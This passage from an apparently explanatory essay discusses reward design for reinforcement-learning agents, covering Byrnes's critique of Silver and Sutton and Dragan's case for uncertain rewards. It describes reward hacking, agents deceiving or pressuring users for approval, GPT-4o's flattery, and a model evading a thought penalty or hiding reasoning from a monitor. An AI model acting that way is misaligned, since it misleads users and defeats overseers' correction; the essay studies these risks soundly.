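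Successes such as Cursor's code suggestions and insulin dosing lend this some support, since both learn from results that arrive quickly and roughly measure what they appear to measure. But a measurement from the world can be as poor a proxy as an opinion. The boat's points were a poor proxy even though they came from real events in its world. Similarly, some drugs lower the heart rate without making anyone fitter, and a phone can count steps while someone shakes it.

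Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future AI will probably consist of reinforcement learning agents, more like MuZero than today's language models. But in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he strongly disagrees that anyone knows, even in outline, how to make such agents care about people. If the final authority is the user's satisfaction, an agent can earn it by helping the user, but also by deceiving or pressuring him, and a more capable agent has more ways of doing so. The agent would therefore also be optimising the user feedback that Silver and Sutton rely on for correction.

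In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes considers rewards that depend on what an agent is thinking as well as what it does. He believes human social and moral instincts work somewhat like this. The idea is attractive because a kind act and a manipulative one can look the same from outside. In the Gemini run, though, the simplest version, a penalty on written thoughts, mainly made the model write fewer of them. A reward based on internal activity might be harder to evade, or it might teach a model to think in ways the monitor does not recognise.

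Other researchers would have the program treat the reward as only partly known. Anca Dragan, who now works on safety at Google and co-wrote its report on the accidental penalty, says in the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* that her field stopped writing objectives down and hoping for the best, and began learning them from people while remaining uncertain about them.

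Uncertainty could help by giving an agent a reason to accept being stopped. Suppose an agent thinks that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting without asking is worth −2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent asks first, and the user allows the action only when it is good, the average value is 0.6 × 10, or 6. An agent that was certain the action was good would see no benefit in asking.

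The result depends on the user's judgement. If he gets half of these decisions wrong, asking is worth −1, and the agent would do better to do nothing. The agent also needs a correct model of how people's answers relate to what they want, which is the problem in Dragan's title. If it treats every hasty approval as a considered wish, it will become certain of what the user wants too soon, and its reward will in effect be fixed again.

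Silver and Sutton's critics and defenders would probably agree that people must be able to revise the reward. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether people would notice in time that it needed revising. People did notice with GPT-4o, because millions of users could see the flattery and the company could restore the old version in days. If a fitness assistant recommended a slightly harmful diet, the problem would be much harder to notice. The user might feel well and say so for years, and their heart rate and step count would look fine.
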